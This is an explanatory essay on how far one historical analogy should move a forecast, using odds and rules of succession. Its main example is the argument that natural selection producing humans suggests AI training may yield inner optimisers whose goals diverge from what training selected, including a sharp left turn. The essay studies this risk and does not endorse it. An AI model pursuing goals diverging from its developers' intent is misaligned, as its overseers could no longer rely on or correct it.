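# Updating a Forecast on a Single Historical Analogy When the Alternative Was Never Observed

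## One past case as evidence for a forecast

Forecasters often argue that because a new case resembles a past one in some respects, it will probably end in a similar way. Philosophers call this an argument by analogy. It matters most when there is little other evidence, since a forecaster with a hundred comparable cases could count how often each outcome occurred. How strong the evidence from a single case is, and so how far it should move a forecast, depends on how that case would have gone without the cause behind it, which usually nobody has observed.

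One disputed example comes from the debate about AI. Natural selection has no foresight or aims, yet it produced humans, who plan ahead and pursue their own aims. Developers build AI systems by a process that is also, loosely, a form of selection, in which a program repeatedly adjusts a system in whatever direction improves its score. Some writers conclude that training may also produce systems that plan ahead and pursue their own aims. Others think the two processes have too little in common for the comparison to be strong evidence. The two sides disagree about the strength of a piece of evidence, and there is a standard way to measure that.

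### Odds and likelihood ratios

A probability is a number from 0 to 1, or a percentage, that expresses how confident somebody is in a claim. Odds express the same confidence as the ratio of the probability that the claim is true to the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Dividing the first number by the sum of both converts odds back to a probability, so odds of 1 to 4 give 1/5, or 20%.

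Odds are useful here because updating them on evidence takes a single multiplication. The University of Dundee's *Bayes’ rule* gives the new odds as the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, uses the example of a medical test. Suppose one patient in five has a disease, so the odds of a patient being sick are 1 to 4. The test comes back positive for 90% of sick patients and 30% of healthy ones, so the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90/30, or 3. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives new odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 100 patients, 18 of the 20 sick ones and 24 of the 80 healthy ones test positive, so 18 of the 42 positive results, or 43%, belong to sick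 people.

Knowing that 90% of sick patients test positive is not enough to interpret a positive result. If 90% of healthy patients also tested positive, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and a positive result would not change the odds. When arguing from history, it is easy to consider only how likely the past case was if the hypothesis is true, and not how likely it was if the hypothesis is false.

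A large ratio can also go with a small final probability. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare use the example of Marfan syndrome, which affects about 1 person in 15,000. A certain eye feature occurs in 70% of people with the syndrome and 7% of people without it, a ratio of 10. The feature is strong evidence, but someone who has it still has only about a 1 in 1,500 chance of having the syndrome. Similarly, two people can agree on how strong a piece of evidence an analogy is and still disagree about the forecast because they started from different odds.

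### Source, target and general factor

Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different things, whether or not the things look alike. An argument by analogy adds an inference. The schema in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* is that a source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target plausibly has that feature too, or one like it. In a forecast, the source is the past case and the target is the future one.

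One of the encyclopedia's examples comes from pharmacology. In 1934, Schaumann was testing synthetic compounds against spasms. One of them, meperidine, had a chemical structure similar to morphine's and made the tails of mice curl into an S, which observers had previously seen only with morphine. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might also share morphine's narcotic effects, and later tests on animals and people showed that it was an effective painkiller. The curled tails would have been very weak evidence for his guess if half of all compounds had caused them.

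Resemblance alone does not make an argument from analogy good, and more resemblance does not reliably make it better. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which might suggest that simple life could exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the warmer Mars was probably the better place for life because cold hinders life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for valid inference by analogy.

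A past case (the source) can be evidence about the case being forecast (the target) when the same cause operates in both. This shared cause is the *general factor*. Aristotle, for example, explained the saltiness of the sea by comparing it with sweat, and he justified the comparison with the principle that natural processes such as heating leave an earthy residue behind. His chemistry is outdated, but his argument has the right structure because it identifies a cause common to both cases.

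Stephen Hawking's calculations imply that black holes give off thermal radiation. Nobody can run an experiment on a black hole, but physicists can build fluid systems in which sound obeys equations of the same form as those for the radiation. *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016), a paper in the philosophy of physics, models the inference from the fluid to the black hole with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which claims bear on which. It proves that if the assumptions behind the fluid model and the black-hole model are independent, an observation in the fluid does not change the probability of the black-hole model, even if the equations match exactly.

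The argument then adds one shared assumption, that physics at extremely high frequencies makes no significant difference to the radiation in any of these systems. If that assumption makes both models more probable, and the observation in the fluid favours the fluid model, then the observation also raises the probability of the black-hole model. This holds only if the physicist is not already certain that the assumption is true or false, because otherwise the observation could not change their confidence in it. The theorem gives the direction of the change but not its size, which a forecaster needs.

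### Evolution as the source case

The usual vocabulary for the evolution example comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019). It defines an optimiser as a system that internally searches through possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for ones that score well by some objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because a human designer did the searching and the cap itself does none.

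An *outer optimiser* is a process that selects or trains systems, and an *inner optimiser* is a system it produces that itself searches for ways to reach goals. (Hubinger and colleagues call these the "base optimizer" and "mesa-optimizer".) In the source case, the outer optimiser is natural selection. To a first approximation, it selects organisms for inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly their success in passing on their genes, including through relatives. Most of the organisms it produces are not optimisers. A plant, for example, carries out routines that selection has filtered. Humans carry out such routines too, but their brains also search for ways to reach goals, and those goals do not generally include increasing the frequency of their own genes in the population. The standard example is people who decide not to have children, though writers disagree about how to describe the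 outcome of evolution.

In the target case, the outer optimiser is a training algorithm, typically some form of gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's numerical settings step by step to improve its score on a task. The trained network may itself be an inner optimiser, but it doesn't have to be, because a network can do well on a task without searching for anything.

In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues call the comparison with evolution "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and add that they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. They base their case on other arguments. A lot of later disagreement is about whether to treat evolution as an illustration, as proof that something can happen, or as evidence about how often it does.

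### Four claims, one fact

People cite the evolution of humans in support of at least four claims:

1. Blind search can reach general intelligence.
2. One optimiser can produce another.
3. The new optimiser's goals can differ from what the outer one selected for.
4. Capability can jump abruptly.

These are separate claims, each with its own general factor, and the same fact can be very strong evidence for one and weak evidence for another.

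The first and oldest case is the evolution of human intelligence. Hans Moravec compared building artificial intelligence with flight, since birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before people managed it. David Chalmers gave the argument two premises: evolution produced human intelligence, and if evolution can do that, then humans can probably do it too before long. Evolution is about the best evidence there could be that intelligence is possible. But Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that the argument also needs intelligence to be "non-hard" for evolution, meaning that a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, so that most planets with life produce human-level intelligence. The general factor is the existence of that path. In their contrasting "hard" scenario,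 evolution succeeds on only 1 planet in 10^1000. It is unclear whether human existence is evidence for one scenario over the other, because in either one, observers would exist only on planets where evolution had succeeded.

One instance is enough to establish the second claim, that an optimiser can produce another optimiser. If that were impossible, the probability of finding humans among evolution's products would be zero, so the likelihood ratio is infinite. But a forecaster wants to know whether training *will* produce inner optimisers. The general factor here would be that internal search is so useful for hard tasks that outer optimisers tend to find it. Plants make it harder to infer this tendency from evolution, because they show that selection also produced vast numbers of organisms that don't use internal search.

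The third claim also has two parts, whether goals can diverge and how often they do. Hubinger and colleagues explain why they might with a toy example, in which an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach the door" and "reach something red" earn the same score in training, so the difference appears only when the agent meets a blue door, or a red object that is not a door. The human case shows that goals can diverge in some such way, if one accepts the usual description of it. It is much weaker evidence about how often they do. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that one hypothesis has goals diverging in 90% of inner optimisers and another has them diverging in 50%. One divergent case is 1.8 times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second, which would raise the first hypothesis's probability from 20% to 31%.

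The fourth claim is that intelligence has a threshold beyond which capability rises steeply. Some writers infer this from the fact that humans pulled far ahead of the other apes quickly by evolutionary standards. (A jump like this that also breaks any match between a system's goals and its makers' intentions is called a *sharp left turn*.) Another explanation is that selection began to favour general intelligence only late, and would have produced it gradually had it favoured it all along. Both explanations predict a late, fast rise, so observing one is little help in deciding between them, and the evidence for this claim looks like the weakest of the four.

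### Three quantities

For any of these claims, the strength of the analogy depends on three quantities. The first is the probability of the outcome in the source case if the general factor exists, and the second is the probability of that outcome if the factor does not exist. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio for the factor. The second is harder to estimate because evolution on Earth ran once and nobody has observed it without the factor. The third is how much the target depends on the factor, which is the difference between the forecasts one would make knowing that the factor exists and knowing that it does not.

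Everybody already knows that humans evolved, and on a strict reading of Bayesian theory, a fact that is already known cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the reasons to doubt that analogies confirm hypotheses at all. One response, which it traces to the philosopher Wesley Salmon among others, is that analogies can still show that a hypothesis deserves a high enough starting probability to be worth testing. A forecaster who wants a number has to estimate, more artificially, how probable the outcome would have looked to someone who knew the conditions but not the result.

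It is easy to overlook how much a forecast depends on the factor that a past case is evidence about, and that dependence can be small for opposite reasons. Shulman and Bostrom consider a plan to create intelligence by rerunning evolution on computers. They estimate that simulating the relevant nervous systems over a billion years of evolution in one year of computing would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of 2012 managed 10^16. They thought shortcuts might save many orders of magnitude but could not say how many. Without those savings, the plan fails even if intelligence is easy for evolution to find, so learning that intelligence is easy to find hardly raises a forecast for the plan. They also observe that somebody confident enough in programmers' ingenuity doesn't need the evolutionary argument. That person expects success even on problems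 that were extremely hard for evolution, so their forecast is high whether or not intelligence was one of those problems.

If the source case bears on the target only through the general factor, the change in the forecast equals the change in the factor's probability multiplied by the dependence, which is the difference between the forecasts with and without the factor. With the numbers from the medical test, the factor starts at odds of 1 to 4, and a likelihood ratio of 3 raises its probability from 20% to 43%. Suppose the forecast for the target is 50% if the factor exists and 20% if it does not. Before the analogy, the forecast is the weighted average, 0.2 times 50% plus 0.8 times 20%, which is 26%. Afterwards it is about 33%. A likelihood ratio of 3 for the factor therefore multiplies the target's odds by only about 1.4. If the forecast were 50% whether or not the factor existed, it would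 stay at 50% however strong the evidence for the factor was.

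## What one observed case can and cannot distinguish

To calculate a likelihood ratio from a past case, a forecaster needs the probability of its outcome under each of two hypotheses, and the case itself supplies only the outcome. One way to get these probabilities is to treat each hypothesis as a claim about how often processes of some kind lead to that outcome. For example, one hypothesis might be that outer optimisers almost always produce inner optimisers with goals of their own, and others might be that they do so about half the time, or rarely. A hypothesis that puts the rate at 95% also implies a 95% probability of the outcome in any one case. So if the outcome occurred in the only observed case, the likelihood ratio between two such hypotheses is the ratio of their rates.

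In the table below, three hypotheses start with equal probabilities and are updated on a single case. "Success" means that the outcome occurred, whether or not anybody wanted it.

| Hypothesis | Rate | Probability before | After one success | After one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always | 0.95 | 33% | 63% | 3% |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Rarely | 0.05 | 33% | 3% | 63% |

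One success favours "almost always" over "rarely" by a factor of 19, but over "half the time" by a factor of only 1.9. It nearly eliminates "rarely" and leaves the probability of "half the time" unchanged. It would also refute a fourth hypothesis, "never", which has a rate of zero. A rate of one in a million would remain possible, but the success would favour "almost always" over it by a factor of 950,000. That factor assumes forecasters would have heard about the case however it turned out, which may not be true of the evolution of intelligence.

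Because no rate can be higher than 1, a single success can favour a hypothesis over "half the time" by at most a factor of 2, and over "80% of the time" by at most 1.25. That is why, in the earlier example, human evolution favoured a 90% rate of goal divergence over a 50% rate by only 1.8. If the cases were independent given the rate, five successes in a row would favour "almost always" over "half the time" by a factor of about 25. A single failure would favour "half the time" over "almost always" by a factor of 10, so one exception counts as much as several confirmations when testing whether an outcome is universal.

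### One success in one trial

People usually think a rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1, with some parts of that range more plausible than others, rather than holding exactly three hypotheses about it. The classical formula for this situation is Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of trials, then divides the first result by the second. After one success in one trial, the probability that the next trial succeeds is 2/3. *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) traces the formula's history and mathematics.

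The rule assumes a uniform prior, meaning that before seeing any cases, the forecaster considers every success rate from 0 to 1 equally likely. Zabell shows that this is equivalent to considering every possible number of successes equally likely. With two cases, zero, one and two successes therefore each have probability 1/3. The first case succeeds whenever there are two successes and half the time when there is one, so its probability of success is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. Both cases succeed with probability 1/3. If the first succeeds, the probability that the second does too is therefore 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3.

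Jeffreys's prior, another common choice, puts more weight on success rates near 0 and 1. Under this prior, the probability is 3/8 that two cases both succeed, 3/8 that both fail, and 1/4 that one succeeds and the other fails. The first case still has a 1/2 probability of success, so the forecast for the second after one success is 3/8 divided by 1/2, or 3/4.

Both forecasters started at 50% and saw the same outcome, but one is now at 67% and the other at 75%. Each forecaster's prior already implied that number as the probability that two cases would turn out alike (2/3 under the uniform prior, 3/8 plus 3/8 under Jeffreys's). They learned from the observation only which outcome to assign that probability to. Laplace's rule gives the same answer as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the observed case and then counting, so only one of the three cases in the count is real.

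Neither prior is clearly correct. Thomas Bayes used the uniform prior in the essay that introduced his theorem, but according to Zabell, his friend Richard Price reported that Bayes came to doubt whether everyone would find it reasonable. With enough data, the choice stops mattering. Laplace applied his rule to 1,826,213 days of recorded sunrises and offered odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun would rise the next day. Switching to Jeffreys's prior would change that probability by less than one in a million, whereas after one observation the switch changes it by eight percentage points. Laplace also thought that understanding what regulates the days and seasons justified far more confidence than his formula gave from the count alone.

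The rule gives even less support to the claim that *every* case will succeed. With a uniform prior, the probability that all N cases succeed after the first n have done so is (n + 1)/(N + 1). For 100 cases, one success raises this probability from about 1% to about 2%. If the first 100 of 1,000 cases succeed, the next has a 99% chance of success, but the chance that all 1,000 will succeed is only about 10%. Zabell writes that when the philosopher C. D. Broad pointed this out in 1918, people took it as a serious setback for the attempt to justify induction by probability.

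One response is to give "always" some probability from the start. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession*, by Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, discusses a rule the British scientist proposed in 1932 that gives a universal generalisation a positive probability. Jeffreys published essentially the same rule a year later for finite populations. These rules fit common sense better, but they don't make a single case stronger evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives "always" a 10% chance and spreads the other 90% evenly over all possible success rates. One success then raises "always" to 18%, so a forecaster who gives it a much higher probability after one case must have started with a much higher one.

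### How alike cases of one kind are

One drawer contains only fair coins. In a second drawer, half the coins have two heads and half have two tails. Someone takes a coin from one of the drawers and tosses it once, and it lands heads. The chance of that was 50% for either drawer, so the toss is no evidence about which drawer the coin came from. But the chance that the same coin lands heads again is 50% if it came from the first drawer and 100% if it came from the second.

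Forecasting from one past case involves the same two quantities. The prior mean, *m*, is how often the forecaster, before seeing any case, expected the outcome to occur. The correlation, *r*, is how strongly the result of one case predicts the result of another case of the same kind. It is 0 for the fair coins and 1 for the two-headed and two-tailed coins.

A beta prior combines the two in a simple formula. Beta priors are a family of curves over the possible rates, with two parameters, *a* and *b*, that work like imaginary past successes and failures. The uniform prior has a and b both equal to 1, and Jeffreys's prior has both equal to 1/2. Before any observation the forecast is m = a/(a + b). A success adds one to a, so the forecast becomes (a + 1)/(a + b + 1). If r stands for 1/(a + b + 1), then (a + b)/(a + b + 1) is 1 − r, and the new forecast is m(1 − r) + r. Rearranged, this is:

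P(next | first) = m + r(1 − m)

This r is the correlation between the outcomes of two cases. Under a beta prior, the variance of the rate is m(1 − m)/(a + b + 1). This is also the covariance of the two outcomes, because they depend on each other only through the rate. Dividing it by the variance of a single yes-or-no outcome, m(1 − m), gives 1/(a + b + 1).

The first success moves the forecast a fraction r of the way to certainty. A forecast of 1/2 rises to 2/3 under the uniform prior, where r = 1/3, and to 3/4 under Jeffreys's prior, where r = 1/2.

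Suppose a forecaster thought an outcome unlikely, with m = 0.1. If r is 0.05, one success moves the forecast to 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9, or 14.5%. If r is 0.3, it moves to 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9, or 37%. These shifts correspond to likelihood ratios of about 1.5 and 5.3 for the next case. Setting r at 0.05 is equivalent to basing the prior on 19 earlier cases, so one more case hardly shifts it, while setting r at 0.3 is equivalent to basing it on between two and three.

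Two people can therefore agree about what happened, start from the same forecast, and still end up at 15% and 37%. Studying the one case more closely won't settle their disagreement, because the chance of that first success was 10% on both views. They have to estimate r from something other than that case, even if they agree that the new case is the same kind as the old one.

A forecaster who can't settle on a value should report a range. Bowater (2025), in *Analogy making as the basis of statistical inference*, treats a prior probability as an analogy with drawing at random from a population whose make-up is known. When the population is known only to be one of several, Bowater recommends calculating with the highest and lowest prior probabilities and treating the two answers as limits. By the same method, a forecaster with m = 0.1 who can only place the correlation r between 0.05 and 0.3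 should say "between 15% and 37%".

### What justifies a high correlation

In *A System of Logic* (1843), the philosopher John Stuart Mill asked why a single instance is sometimes "sufficient for a complete induction", while in other cases a huge number of agreeing instances does so little. When a chemist announces the properties of a newly discovered substance, people who trust the chemist's accuracy assume that every sample will behave the same way. They want the experiment repeated only if they doubt that it was done properly. But even if every crow on record were black, the word of one reliable witness who had caught a grey one in an unexplored region would outweigh all those records. Mill thought that whoever could answer his question had solved the problem of induction.

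Mill offered at least part of an answer in his next chapter. For centuries Europeans had seen only white swans and only people whose heads were above their shoulders, but a report of black swans was easier to believe than Pliny's report of men with heads beneath their shoulders. Mill explained that people know from experience of many other animals that colour varies more than general anatomy does. We can therefore use experience of other classes to judge how far to trust a few instances of a new one.

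A 1955 example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman makes this more precise. Someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some hold only black marbles and others only white ones. They then draw one black marble from a new bag. On its own, that marble is weak evidence about the rest of the bag, but after the earlier bags it is reasonable to conclude that the whole bag is black. Goodman called the belief behind this inference, that each bag in the stack is uniform in colour, an *overhypothesis*. It determines how much we can infer from one marble, even though it doesn't specify the colour of any bag.

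Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, built a statistical model that learns such beliefs from data. It estimates the make-up of each bag and, at the same time, how uniform bags are in general. A parameter called alpha represents that uniformity, and a small alpha corresponds to a high r. Kemp and colleagues gave the model 20 members from each of 20 imaginary tribes. Everyone in a tribe had the same skin colour, brown in half the tribes and white in the other half, while obesity rates ranged from 10% to 40%. Given one brown, obese member of a new tribe, the model predicted that 99% of the tribe would be brown, but it needed many more examples to predict that most were obese.

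For comparison, a version of the model that could not learn about uniformity predicted 75% for both skin colour and obesity. Its fixed settings amount to Jeffreys's prior, which gives 3/4 after one success. The 20 earlier tribes accounted for the entire difference between this 75% and the full model's 99%.

The model also shows what kind of evidence can establish that a class is uniform. Kemp and colleagues gave it 64 marbles, divided evenly among different numbers of bags, with every bag uniform. Thirty-two marbles from each of two bags supported confident predictions about those two bags but provided little information about bags in general. Two marbles from each of 32 bags provided the most information about uniformity. One marble from each of 64 bags provided none, because a single marble can't be compared with another from its bag. Similarly, a long list of historical cases, each the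 only known one of its kind, may improve a forecaster's estimate of m but can't provide an estimate of r.

A few examples can, however, be enough to teach a learner which feature of a single case to generalize from. Kemp and colleagues describe an experiment by Smith and others (2002) in which 17-month-old children learned made-up names for four kinds of object from eight objects, two of each kind. The two had the same shape but differed in size, texture and colour. After eight weeks, the experimenters showed the children one object of a new kind and asked them to pick another like it from three candidates. The children chose the one with the same shape 70% of the time, and 65% in a repeat of the experiment, where guessing would give 33%. Other children had the same training but never heard the objects' names, and they did not generalize by shape to new kinds. Kemp and colleagues' model does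 not predict this.

A belief about uniformity can cover outcomes nobody has seen before. Someone who thinks each bag of marbles is all one colour, and who draws a green marble from a new bag, will expect the rest of that bag to be green even if every earlier bag was black or white. So the novelty of human intelligence is not in itself a reason to set r low.

### How people generalise from one case

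People seem to reason in roughly this way without being taught to. In *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning*, Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues (1983) asked 46 University of Michigan psychology students, most of whom had taken no college statistics course, to imagine exploring a little-known island. The students read about a blue bird called a shreeble that nested in a eucalyptus tree, a brown, obese man of the Barratos tribe, and a rare element called floridium that burned with a green flame and conducted electricity. Depending on the questionnaire, they read about one, three or twenty examples, all with the same property. They then estimated what percentage of all shreebles, male Barratos or samples of floridium would share it, and explained why.

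From a single example, the students most often estimated 100% for both properties of floridium and for the tribe's skin colour. They generalised less from twenty blue shreebles or twenty obese men than from one sample of floridium, and the difference was statistically significant. More examples clearly raised their estimates for obesity and seemed to raise those for the birds' colour, though the result for colour could easily have been chance (p = 0.11).

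The reasons they gave fit this pattern. The table combines the answers for all three sample sizes, so its percentages are not specific to the one-example case. It also leaves out students who gave neither reason.

| Property | Said the class is uniform | Their estimate | Said the class varies | Their estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floridium, conducts electricity | 31 | 98% | 8 | 82% |
| Floridium, burns green | 31 | 97% | 6 | 82% |
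| Barratos, brown skin | 31 | 98% | 8 | 80% |
| Shreeble, nests in eucalyptus | 8 | 96% | 19 | 78% |
| Shreeble, blue | 6 | 95% | 22 | 75% |
| Barratos, obese | 5 | 79% | 31 | 53% |

Because the island was imaginary, the experiment shows that people adjust to how uniform they think a class is, but not whether they judge its uniformity correctly. Another study discussed by Nisbett and colleagues suggests they may not. Quattrone and Jones (1980) showed students at Princeton and Rutgers a video of one student making a choice, such as whether to wait alone or in company, and asked what 100 other participants had chosen. Viewers generalised more from that one person when they believed he attended the other university, plausibly because people know how varied their own group is and assume that members of groups they know less well are more alike. The same habit would lead forecasters to set r too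 high for the processes they know least about.

To set r for the evolution example, a forecaster has to decide whether it is more like floridium or more like obesity. Chemists expect samples of an element to behave alike because its atoms are alike. A high r for evolution needs a comparable justification, such as a mechanism that would operate whenever a strong outer optimiser works on a hard problem. Natural selection has produced varied results, including plants, which suggests a lower r. The right value may also depend on the property, just as one Barratos man was enough to convince most students about skin colour but not about weight. Human evolution could be a good guide to whether strong selection produces internal search but a poor guide to what the resulting goals will be, so a forecaster needs a separate r for each claim.

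## Stating what happened in the case

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires settling what the evidence is, and the calculations so far assumed that everybody agrees which outcome occurred. Agreement is easy with an element like floridium, because its flame is either green or not, but harder with the claim that humans' goals differ from what natural selection favoured. People who accept much the same facts about human history disagree about whether it shows *alignment*, meaning a match between an agent's goals and whatever the process that produced it selected for. Some describe it as a failure of alignment, some as a great success, and others as too unclear to classify.

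The hypotheses also need fixed wording. They concern what usually happens when a strong selection process produces agents with goals of their own. Under *exact match*, the agents pursue exactly what the process selected for. Under *small divergence*, their goals differ from it but still serve it fairly well when conditions change. Under *large divergence*, they abandon it for most purposes once conditions change. Hardly anyone in the dispute defends exact match, so a forecaster mostly needs to know how well the human case distinguishes small divergence from large.

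### People who do not pursue fitness

Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, argues that training a system hard on an exact measure doesn't produce a system that keeps pursuing that measure in new conditions. His evidence is that humans don't explicitly pursue inclusive genetic fitness, even though natural selection optimised their ancestors for it. He calls human evolution the only known case of an outer optimiser producing general intelligence.

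His earlier essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) describes what the opposite outcome would look like. Agents who cared purely about genetic fitness would have sex only to reproduce, and would give up sweets as soon as sweets harmed their chances of reproducing. Grandmothers would look after their grandchildren, then kill themselves once they became a net drain on resources.

People are not like that, which all but refutes exact match. But this observation is almost as likely under small divergence as under large divergence. Nobody in ancient Sumer could have aimed at inclusive genetic fitness, because the term dates from 1964, as Jacob Cannell points out in the discussion of an essay described below. According to a comment on Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), evolutionary psychologists gave up the idea of fitness-maximising minds in the late 1980s. They think brains respond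 to things that usually go along with fitness, such as food, mates and kin. If they are right, the same would be true of almost any evolved animal, however well its goals served its genes.

Soares asks people to distinguish two claims. The first, which he hopes is uncontroversial, is that humans do not literally optimise for fitness. The second is that a future would be bad if AI systems cared about goodness only as much as humans care about fitness. He says the second claim is stronger and needs its own argument.

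Describing people's behaviour is more informative. Yudkowsky and Soares restated the evolutionary argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An online supplement to the book, *A lot of people want kids*, answers the objection that humans are aligned after all. People compete for promotions and university places far more than for chances to donate to sperm and egg banks, and the banks have to pay donors. Most tyrants never tried to have thousands of children, and birth rates are falling.

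In the opposite outcome, men might spend their life savings on the chance to donate sperm, as a commenter in the same discussion suggested. Such behaviour is at least somewhat more likely under small divergence than under large divergence, so its absence is some evidence for large divergence, though it is hard to say how much. A stronger drive to reproduce might have left human ancestors less time to maintain a community or think about their surroundings, activities that also helped children survive. In that case, even well-matched goals would include a limited desire for children.

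### The drives that selection favoured

In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala (2023) argues that Yudkowsky misdescribes the target of selection. Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths has 100 moths, which carry 120 copies of a gene for light colouring and 80 of a gene for dark. The breeder lets more of the pale moths breed, and the next generation carries 5,400 copies of the light gene and 2,600 of the dark one. Dividing the new numbers by the old gives the light gene a fitness of 45 and the dark gene a fitness of 32.5. These figures measure how strongly the breeder favoured each gene, but the breeder was selecting for pale moths.

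The traits that natural selection favours change over time. Industrial pollution in England favoured dark moths, and cleaner air later favoured light ones. Among humans, selection favoured the desire to have sex, have children and protect them, and Sotala observes that most people still want these things. In the opposite outcome, parents would have largely stopped caring about their children, or people would have developed new drives with no ancestral counterpart.

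A commenter called leogao replied that the moth breeder is a special case. The breeder can choose a colour arbitrarily, and that choice determines which moths are fit. In the wild the order is reversed, because dark moths become common when being dark helps them survive and reproduce. Survival and reproduction are therefore a better candidate for the target than any particular colour.

According to *AGI Ruin*, human behaviour stayed in line with fitness for a long time and then departed from it in a late burst of technology that included contraception. Sotala disagrees, citing anthropological evidence that people have always limited their families, by infanticide or neglect if necessary. Fieldworkers among the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, recorded 54 infanticides in 141 births. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, also have smaller families than farmers, who need children as workers.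 If people have always weighed children against other things, smaller modern families may result from the same drives as before.

leogao accepted that the drives persist but said that the case for divergence had never denied it. The worry is that drives which once led reliably to reproduction now lead to fewer children because circumstances have changed. So large divergence predicts Sotala's description nearly as well as small divergence does. In response, Sotala separated a weak claim from a strong one. The weak claim is that a goal may stop serving its original purpose when the context changes, and Sotala accepts it. The strong claim, which Sotala rejects, is that the human record gives reason to expect behaviour to depart from the intended goal until it is practically unrecognisable.

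### A very successful species

In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Cannell (2023) uses the same case to argue for the opposite conclusion. He scores a species by how many copies of its genes exist, and estimates that humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. By this standard, human intelligence is a great alignment success, whatever individual humans want.

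Cannell describes what failure would have looked like. If intelligent minds commonly turned against reproduction, there should be ruins left by extinct intelligent species, such as dinosaurs or ancient relatives of elephants, and nobody has found any. But one commenter pointed out that there would also be no ruins if such failures were common but intelligence was rare. In that case, the lack of ruins is weak evidence about how often goals diverge.

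The growth of the human population has a similar weakness as evidence. In a later dialogue with Cannell, *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), TekhneMakre argues that technology brings power and that power temporarily brings more copies of human DNA, whatever people are trying to achieve. A species with different goals might also have farmed, built cities and multiplied. Cannell objects to the word "temporarily" because it assumes a future decline that nobody has observed, and says only the historical record counts as evidence. TekhneMakre answers that people's present intentions are part of that record, and that some people already hope to leave DNA behind.

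The two writers also mean different things by "humans" and "evolution". TekhneMakre compares individual people with the selection that shaped the human lineage, which mostly favoured genes that became more common relative to their rivals. Cannell compares humanity as a whole with a broader tendency for things that copy themselves to become common. These standards can conflict. TekhneMakre imagines a gene that slightly helps its carriers reproduce, while each copy in the population slightly lowers everyone's reproduction, including the carriers'. The gene spreads to every member of the species even if the species then dies out, in which case it has succeeded by relative frequency but failed by total numbers.

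A more recent essay, *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (January 2026), by the pseudonymous writer peralice, questions what a gene is in this argument. Natural selection spreads heritable traits, and the molecule that carries them matters only as a means of passing them on. If selection favoured copies of the molecule for their own sake, it would be puzzling that animals do not pack extra copies of their genome into every cell, which would take almost no resources. Most people want a future with many people like themselves in it, so peralice considers humans "somewhat" aligned.

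In their supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a hypothetical treatment that would replace all the DNA in a person's cells with other molecular machinery and make the person immune to disease. They expect that most parents would eventually want it for their children, and conclude that people care about having children and families rather than about their genes. But if what matters is the trait, parents who choose the treatment may not be giving up anything that selection favoured, provided their children can still pass their traits on.

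More facts about the past may not settle which description is right. A commenter on Cannell's essay observes that the history of life so far is exactly what one would expect from a process selecting for copies of DNA. It is also what one would expect from a process selecting for copies in any format that works the same way. The two descriptions differ in what they imply about a future in which people replace their DNA.

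### How the wording changes the ratio

For each description, the table below lists an outcome that would have contradicted it and the description's probability under large and small divergence. The probabilities are made up, but they follow the arguments above. For example, the probability of a numerous species under large divergence is 50% because technology can increase a species' numbers whatever the species wants.

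| Description | Contrary outcome | Large divergence | Small divergence | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People do not aim at genetic fitness | People judge every choice by its effect on their genes | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.04 |
| People pass up easy ways to have more descendants | Men pay to donate sperm | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.6 |
| People still have the drives that selection favoured | Parents stop caring about their children | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
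| The species became very numerous | The species died out soon after becoming intelligent | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.56 |

A forecaster who gave large divergence a 50% chance would move to 61% using only the second description and to 36% using only the fourth. All four descriptions are true, so the forecaster would be wrong to use just one. It would also be wrong to multiply the four ratios together as if they came from separate cases. For instance, people who do not aim at fitness are more likely to pass up chances to have descendants, so multiplying the first two ratios would partly count the same fact twice.

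A forecaster does better to describe the case in one statement that includes everything both sides accept, such as "most people want children, few try to have as many as they could, and the species is far more numerous than other apes", and then estimate how probable the whole statement is under each hypothesis. Some parts of the statement favour large divergence and others favour small, so the ratio of the two probabilities is probably not far from 1.

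#### Too much detail

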